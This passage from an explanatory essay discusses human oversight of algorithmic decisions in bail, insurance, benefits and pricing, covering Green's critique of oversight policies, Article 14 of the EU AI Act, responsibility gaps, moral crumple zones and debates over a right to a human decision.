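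Better tools can also make reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking debt claims that a court may grant because the defendant hasn't responded. The assistant raised their accuracy in judging whether a claim met the legal requirements by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per check by over 25%. Reviewers also made 48% fewer errors about the defendant's address, which matters because a defendant may not have responded if the court's letters went to the wrong place.

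### Green's case against oversight rules

Legislators have mostly assumed that review works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green first objects that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect.

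His second point is that the policies can make matters worse by making flawed systems acceptable. An agency that would struggle to defend an inaccurate or intrusive algorithm can promise that a person will check its output. Critics then argue about how well people check the output, and the agency no longer has to justify using the algorithm at all.

Green finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to see COMPAS scores partly because the score had not changed Loomis's sentence. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to look at scores that aren't allowed to change any.

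Oversight rules also shift blame towards junior staff, so an organisation can take credit for its software's accuracy while blaming failures on the person checking it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, representatives of the three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective had made serious mistakes, but he hadn't chosen to buy the system.

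Green proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm before they use it. He would ban some uses outright, such as face recognition by police. For the rest, the agency would consider how far the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions largely alone. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision depends heavily on individual circumstances, people would decide without it. In cases between these two, people would decide, and the agency could give them the algorithm's advice only if experiments showed that it helped. Developers would run these experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the algorithm.

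The agency would then publish its reasons and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. The city council discusses a department's report at an open meeting and votes on it.

This plan would put responsibility on the people who choose the system, and it would produce the evidence about influence that is now missing for VioGén. But it holds algorithms to a higher standard than unaided officials, who may be worse and don't have to be tested. Councillors could also approve a harmful system because it is popular. The plan covers only government agencies, but private companies run the algorithms in most of the seven cases.

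Green is also somewhat more pessimistic than the studies justify. He acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people contributed a good deal when they were better at the task than the AI.

### Review as a chance to be heard

Defenders of human review can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. Someone who loses a benefit or a hospital bed may want to explain her situation to a person who can understand it and has to answer for the decision. Green partly agrees, writing that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics or context, and that people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

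The reply justifies some kinds of review better than others. A Cigna doctor who signs refusals in batches doesn't hear from patients, so her review does little for their dignity or for accuracy. An appeal can serve both, because the patient is heard and can supply facts the software lacked. In the benefits example, a reviewer who hears from claimants would probably correct more than 30% of the errors she sees.

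But appeals depend on people coming forward. Green objects that appeals put the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, who may lack the time or knowledge to appeal. An organisation can partly answer this objection by telling people clearly how to appeal and by continuing payment or treatment until a person has decided the appeal.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

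The EU's AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police. Where the rule does apply, the second check may still be no more independent than the line-up in Robert Williams's case.

Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an organisation using a high-risk system has its own duty to ensure that the people overseeing it are competent. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) argues that reviewers also need time, information, incentives and mental engagement to challenge a machine's output. The Act deals fairly well with information, but it sets no minimum time per case and doesn't forbid targets like naviHealth's. Article 14 requires that a person can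 override the system, but it doesn't require evidence that overrides improve decisions, which was Green's complaint.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as policing, justice and credit assessment. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

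The insurance entry in the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it may not cover software that flags claims for refusal. The areas Legal 500 names don't include rents or shop prices. A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt from the duties unless its provider significantly changes the design afterwards, which gives companies a reason to leave older systems unchanged.

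## How the ethical questions change as algorithms are given more power

How troubling it is to use an algorithm depends partly on how much of the decision people still make, and partly on how much harm a bad decision can do. Laws that require human oversight are generally based on the first consideration. But a bail score may contribute to a defendant spending weeks in jail, even though the judge can ignore it. Nobody reviews the price of a box of cereal in an online shop, but if the software sets it too high, the shopper loses perhaps 40 cents.

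The assumption rests on several objections. Some get stronger as organisations delegate more to algorithms, others apply just as much when algorithms only give advice, and one arises mainly because a person is still involved.

### Six ethical concerns

In *The ethics of algorithms*, Mittelstadt and colleagues raise six concerns about how algorithms turn data into evidence for a conclusion and trigger an action based on that conclusion. Three are about the evidence, two are about the action, and the last, traceability, is about both.

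| Concern | Applies to | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | Evidence | A probability doesn't justify acting in this case | A bank refuses everyone with 490 points, though almost nine in ten would repay |
| Inscrutable evidence | Evidence | People can't see how the data led to the conclusion | The owner of COMPAS keeps its formula secret |
| Misguided evidence | Evidence | The data are wrong, incomplete or biased | Someone else's missed payment lowers a credit score |
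| Unfair outcomes | Action | Acting on the result treats some people unjustly | A uniform threshold excludes one racial group more often |
| Transformative effects | Action | The system changes how people see the world or organise it | Readers keep following activists they found through X's feed |
| Traceability | Responsibility for both | It is hard to find the cause of a harm and who should answer for it | Target and Instacart each denied setting the prices |

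Collecting more data doesn't necessarily improve the evidence. Tsamados and colleagues note in a later update, also called *The ethics of algorithms*, that software predicting how patients will fare can use their vital signs but not their will to live. Extra data can also produce more meaningless correlations.

The three concerns about evidence don't depend on who makes the final decision. COMPAS's formula was secret when a judge read the score, and it would be just as secret if a computer passed the sentence. Delegating the decision to an algorithm mainly affects whether anyone can stop bad evidence before it does harm.

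Responsibility doesn't get steadily harder to trace as automation increases, either. If a shop's own software sets a price, the shop is plainly responsible for it. Responsibility is often less clear when two companies share the work, as with credit scores.

### Who is to blame

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn could cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it, and that a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.

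One reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to use a machine they know is unpredictable. A landlord who switches on auto-accept doesn't know what next month's rents will be, but she knows they will change without her approval. Tsamados and colleagues also cite a warning against letting organisations escape responsibility by building systems too complex to explain.

Few of the systems in the seven cases fit Matthias's description. Identifiable people set the PSA's points, VioGén's formula and Cigna's list, and could change them. The closest match is the simulated pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without being told to. A shop owner whose software did this might not deserve blame, but the law could still make her repay customers. Compensation doesn't fill the gap completely, because after a death, for example, a family may want someone to admit fault as well as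 pay.

Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but the control room's indicator light showed only that the system had signalled it to close.

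A moral crumple zone requires a person close to the machine, so the risk arises mainly with systems that are advisory or have a nominal reviewer. The Cigna doctors who sign refusals in batches are in this position. If the software refused claims openly in the company's name, patients would be angry at Cigna instead. The nearest person may deserve some blame, as the detective in Robert Williams's case did, but Elish objects to blaming people far more than their control over the outcome justifies.

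Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define control in a way that doesn't require someone to watch every decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons that ought to guide the decision.
- **Tracing:** the outcome can be traced to at least one person, involved in designing or using the system, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for it.

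Cigna's list does badly on tracking, because a typing error in a code can trigger a refusal without any change in the patient's need for the test. The doctor who signs refusals in bulk doesn't satisfy tracing, though the people who wrote the list might. Kentucky's automatic release programme does better on both, although no judge sees the case. It responds to the charge and the defendant's record, and the judiciary wrote the rules and can answer for them. By this standard, a system that decides cases without human review can be under better control than one in which a doctor signs every refusal.

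Tracking is hard to apply when people disagree about which reasons should count, because someone has to decide whose interests matter before anyone can test whether the software tracks them. RealPage's software, for example, allegedly responded very well to landlords' reasons for wanting higher rents, and renters objected to this.

### Judging people as individuals

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns defends human discretion on grounds of individual justice, the principle that each case should be assessed on its own merits. An algorithm can assess someone only by the categories it has data on. If a fact outside those categories ought to change the result, a person has to notice it.

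*When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes a system for deciding who should get a state-funded carer, which included a question about foot problems. An assessor visited one applicant and recorded no foot problems, because the applicant was an amputee. The assessor had met the applicant, but the form had no place to record the amputation, which was the most important fact.

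The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose work Barocas and colleagues discuss, doubts that anyone can be judged purely as an individual. Suppose a car insurer charges a skilled driver more because she has a red sports car, a type that is often in accidents. She can get a lower price by installing a device that records how she drives. Even then, the insurer is comparing her with other people, now those who drive as she does. On this view, her complaint about the original price was really that the insurer had left out relevant information.

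Schauer accepts that collecting more information can cost more than it is worth. But Barocas and colleagues point out that people are often willing to supply it themselves at almost no cost, and cannot do so when the software has no field for it. They also question why the insurer's own costs and benefits should determine how much detail is enough.

Individual justice also involves deciding whether a fact should count at all. If a woman misses two payments in the month her husband dies, the missed payments may accurately predict that she will miss more, but many people would think it wrong to hold them against her. Legislators can write some of this mercy into general rules, but they can't list every circumstance in advance. Many American states, for example, limit how far car insurers may count such events against a customer.

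Discretion has a drawback too, because another widow with the same record may get a less sympathetic loan officer. Binns recognises that individual justice can conflict with other kinds of fairness. The case for discretion is strongest where unusual facts often matter, as in detention and medical care. It is weak for health insurance premiums that follow a legal formula.

### Legitimacy and understanding

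An algorithm could be accurate, and somebody could be responsible for it, and people might still object to being governed by something they can't understand. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), turns this into an argument about legitimacy, the quality that gives a public body the right to exercise coercive power. "Algocracy" is his term for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

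1. A legitimate public decision procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for participation and understanding.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher compares the worry about rule by algorithms with the worry about rule by experts, who may decide well but for reasons the public can't follow. He also gives the example of Amazon warehouses, where software assigns goods to any free shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The method is efficient and its purpose is easy to grasp, but workers can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public administration could gradually become like this as officials adopt one useful system after another.

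Danaher thinks people who are subject to coercion should be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, not just know roughly what it is for, such as finding likely tax evaders. He sees three obstacles to designing systems that people understand: secrecy laws, machine learning whose results even programmers can't explain, and the way new software is built on top of old.

Danaher's second premise is too sweeping. Anyone with the PSA's published tables can recalculate a defendant's scores, but no one can do the same with a judge's intuition. An algorithm can therefore make part of a decision easier to understand. Danaher's argument applies much better to COMPAS.

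Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the government's obligations. He adds that an algorithm making decisions doesn't seem to be bound by such obligations in the way a human ruler is. This matters for an imagined state run by software, but in the seven cases people and organisations use the algorithms, and a court that buys one still has a duty to give reasons.

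Danaher is concerned with public bodies. Barocas and colleagues argue that private companies need legitimacy too, and need more of it the more power they have over people's lives. They separate three kinds of automation, each with its own problems:

- **Applying existing rules.** Software carries out a policy that people have already written, such as who qualifies for a benefit. Programmers may misread the policy, or fill in its gaps themselves and so make policy without authority.
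- **Imitating human judgement.** Software learns from past human decisions, such as teachers' marks for essays. It may copy the teachers' prejudices, or reward long words because good essays tend to contain them.
- **Learning rules from data.** Software finds whatever best predicts a chosen outcome. The result depends heavily on that choice, and the outcome that is easiest to measure, such as arrests, may differ from the one that matters.

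An organisation can use an algorithm to make a rule that a person applies, or use software to apply a rule that people wrote. With the PSA, a statistical analysis largely determined the points, but a judge decides what to do with them. With health insurance premiums, software applies the formula automatically, but Congress decided which facts it may use. The premiums therefore involve far more delegation than the bail scores if we measure only who makes the final decision, but less if we measure who decided which facts matter.

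*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it. Critics could improve their arguments by asking who had the right to choose a rule as well as who applied it.

### When everyone uses the same system

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), examine the complaint that algorithms treat people arbitrarily. A decision can be arbitrary because the decision-maker applies the rules inconsistently, or because there is no good reason for the rules. Barocas and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes.

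Creel and Hellman argue that one company's arbitrary decision is not usually a special moral wrong, because the person can try another company. The wrong arises when many companies use the same algorithm, or different ones trained on the same data, and all reject the same person.

In an invented example, 1,000 people who would all repay a loan each apply to ten lenders. Every lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. The lenders may make these mistakes independently, or they may all use the same score and threshold.

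| | Independent mistakes | Same score and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People refused at least once | About 651 | 100 |
| People refused by all ten | Almost certainly none | 100 |

If lenders share a system that wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 applicants, those 100 can't borrow from anyone, while the other 900 have no trouble. If each lender made the same number of mistakes independently, most people would be wrongly rejected by some lenders, but everyone could still get a loan. Checking each lender's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the error rate is the same in both cases.

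This harm can occur even when algorithms are given little authority. It would be just as bad if a loan officer at each bank read the same score and decided to follow it. Human lenders who share a prejudice can also shut the same people out without using an algorithm.

Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness. A lender might approve a small random share of applicants just below its threshold, so that nobody is refused everywhere for the same reason. The lender would expect to lose money on these loans but would learn how often such applicants repay. Randomness is a poor answer to errors that a credit bureau can correct, such as someone else's missed payment on an applicant's file, and it would be hard to justify as a way to decide who goes to jail.

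### The case for delegating more

Delegation can also make decisions fairer. Software applies the same rule every time, while two officials, or one official on different days, may treat people in the same situation differently. Barocas and colleagues note that inconsistency also makes it hard for people to plan, because they can't tell what they need to do to get a loan or a job.

An auditor can also test an algorithm in ways that don't work on a person. She can change a defendant's age and rerun the calculation to see exactly what difference it makes, whereas a judge can't forget a case and decide it afresh. Building a predictive system also forces an organisation to state what it is trying to achieve. Research cited by Barocas and colleagues found that American housing authorities put veterans ahead of families with especially heavy rent burdens, without making clear why.

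Critics of automation should therefore compare the machine's failures with those of people, as Langford (2020) argues. But often they should compare the machine with an office rather than one unaided official. Barocas and colleagues point out that organisations already use written rules, required reasons and appeals to limit arbitrary decisions by hiring, lending and admissions staff. Automating a decision can remove those protections. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, which arguments for automation based on human error tend to overlook.

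A consistent system can also repeat the same mistake in many cases. Over about 20 years, British courts relied on flawed accounting software to convict hundreds of local post office operators of theft or fraud.

### A right to a human decision

Many governments have endorsed some right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three versions: a right to appeal an algorithm's decision to a person, a right to opt out of automation before a decision is made, and a ban on machines making certain decisions.

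In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible reasons for a right to have a human, rather than a machine, make the state's decisions: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the lack of individual consideration, and wider effects on society. He finds none of them justifies a general right. Part of his argument is that people are involved in machine decisions too, since they choose the data and the goal. The main difference is that they do this before the case arises.

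Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes. The city abandoned the tool in 2018 under pressure from residents, and the people who then chose where to dig found far fewer dangerous pipes. A right to have humans choose would not have helped a family still drinking water from a dangerous pipe.

But he also discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious person looked into it. Taylor's need for someone to correct a mistake about her is compatible with Flint's need for the best available prediction about thousands of pipes.

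Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also cover fair procedure, privacy and equality. He would still keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgement or where nothing measurable corresponds to the goal. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) draws the practical lesson that a flawed machine should usually be improved rather than replaced with people.

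A score is well calibrated, in the ordinary statistical sense, if its probabilities are right for groups. A bank using a well-calibrated credit score could still refuse many people who would have repaid, and each of them might have information that the score left out. Huq's doubts are therefore a stronger objection to a right to opt out than to a right to be heard after a refusal.

But appeals can also add errors. An essay in Psyche gives the hypothetical example of students who rightly received low grades. If mainly those with wealthy parents appeal, and some reviewers wrongly raise their marks, the grades become less accurate and less fair. The essay recommends checking how well the whole system performs as well as reviewing individual complaints.

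### What delegation adds to the stakes

How much an organisation delegates to an algorithm is separate from how much harm a mistake can do. A mistake in an advisory bail score can do more harm than one in an automatically set grocery price, even though a judge makes the final bail decision.

| | Bail score | Grocery price |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Advisory | Executive |
| Likely loss for one person | Possibly her liberty | Cents, or a few dollars |
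| Can it be undone? | Not time already spent in jail | Yes, with a refund |
| How many people does it affect? | Those arrested in the places that use it | Possibly millions |
| Can she contest it? | Yes, with a lawyer's help | Yes, but she may never notice |
| Can she go elsewhere? | No | Usually |

Software that sets grocery prices can affect far more people than a single jail decision. If it overcharges five million shoppers by 20 cents each, they lose $1 million in total. That isn't necessarily worse than one wrongful month in jail, since no shopper is much poorer, while the prisoner may lose his job and home. The shop has still gained $1 million it shouldn't have. A fine or a limit on prices could deal with all five million overcharges at once, while having a person approve every price would be an expensive way to prevent 20-cent losses.

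Banks let software flag suspicious card payments and give customers little opportunity to contest the model. Barocas and colleagues think this is usually acceptable, because American law generally limits the customer's loss to $50 and the bank bears most of the cost of errors. A bank needs a much better justification for letting software refuse mortgages, even though it delegates no more of the decision.

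Comparing different roles for an algorithm in the same cases shows what delegation itself adds. When Utah's judges couldn't see the PSA's recommendation, their decisions differed from it in about 58% of cases. Making the recommendation binding would have changed all of those decisions, nearly ten times the net effect of showing it to the judges as advice.

But about nine in ten of those changes would have spared a defendant cash bail, because the judges in Utah were usually harsher than the recommendation. Giving the algorithm more authority there would have made decisions less severe. The effect would probably be different in Dane County, where the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. Delegating more to a system makes its quality matter more, but doesn't determine whether people are better or worse off.

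### Letting software make only lenient decisions

One compromise is to let software approve cases automatically but require a person to make any refusal. Kentucky's release programme and Medicare's WISeR trial both work broadly this way. This avoids much of the objection about individual justice, because someone who gets what she asked for has little reason to demand a hearing.

It works less well when a decision that favours one person harms another. A low VioGén rating means fewer police checks on the man, but it can leave the woman without protection. A favourable decision can also harm the person who receives it, as when a lender automatically approves a loan that the borrower can't afford.

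Leniency towards some applicants also reduces the chances of others when there isn't enough to go round. Suppose 1,000 families apply for 100 flats and software immediately gives 80 of the flats to the highest scorers. The software hasn't refused anyone, but the other 920 families are left competing for 20 flats, however carefully a person reads their applications.

The compromise is most convincing for benefits that one person can receive without leaving less for others, and where a mistaken approval does little harm. Even then, someone should check who gets the quick approvals. If one group consistently waits weeks for a person to decide, the automatic decisions can be unfair even if none of them is a refusal.

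### Decisions that should never be delegated

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose that a person must take part in making certain government decisions, however good algorithms become. This "non-delegable core" covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They would not count supervising from a distance or reviewing the result afterwards as taking part.

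The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues base their argument on accountability, and leave open whether an algorithm could decide as well as a person. A government can log what an algorithm did and inspect its reasoning, but it can't punish the algorithm or remove it from office as it can an official. They think legitimate power requires someone who can bear those consequences.

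They also expect the problem to get worse as algorithms improve. The better a system performs, the harder it is for an official to justify disagreeing with it, and an official who always defers has in effect delegated the decision. Their example of what can go wrong is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people automated demands to repay benefits. The government gradually removed human review of the notices, and hundreds of thousands of the debts later proved unlawful. Only a public inquiry established who was accountable.

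Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people are already responsible because they write the rules. They reply that the core consists of decisions for which rules written in advance are inadequate. The second is that another AI could check the first. They reply that this adds a step without reaching a person who can answer for the result. The third, which they take most seriously, is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but say it improves the decisions without providing anyone to answer for them.

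Engin and colleagues' first reply covers only part of the core. It fits decisions that need moral judgement in context, but some coercive decisions, such as speeding fines, can follow a completely clear rule. Read literally, the proposal would require an official to take part in deciding every fine. It might also rule out Kentucky's automatic release, which concerns a fundamental right but mostly benefits defendants. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundaries for others to work out in each field.

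The history of accountability that Engin and colleagues give raises another difficulty. In the older model they describe, a minister was responsible for every decision made under her authority, even though she couldn't have taken part in all of them. If a minister can answer for a benefits decision that a junior official made, it isn't obvious why she couldn't answer for one made by software she approved. Engin and colleagues could reply that the junior official is also accountable, but the software isn't. That is a good reason to name a responsible person for each system, but it doesn't show that this person has to take part in every case.

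Putting a person in every decision could also create more moral crumple zones. Engin and colleagues reject nominal oversight and acknowledge that good institutions depend on a culture in which people are willing to challenge algorithms, but they don't say how to create such a culture.

A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It would require a person to make the decision when the state is about to impose a serious harm that it can't undo, and when the right answer may depend on facts or moral considerations that nobody listed beforehand. The rule would cover pretrial detention but not a routine speeding fine. The person would also need to hear from the defendant and have time to disagree with the score.

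Engin and colleagues also propose a way to address harm that builds up over many decisions. Ranking one post above another violates nobody's rights, but millions of such choices can narrow what the public reads and discusses. A person can't take part in every choice, so Engin and colleagues call for an institution that continuously monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it. Such an institution suits news feeds much better than a human reviewer would. But it could also abuse its power over what millions of people read, especially if it answers to the government they are reading about.
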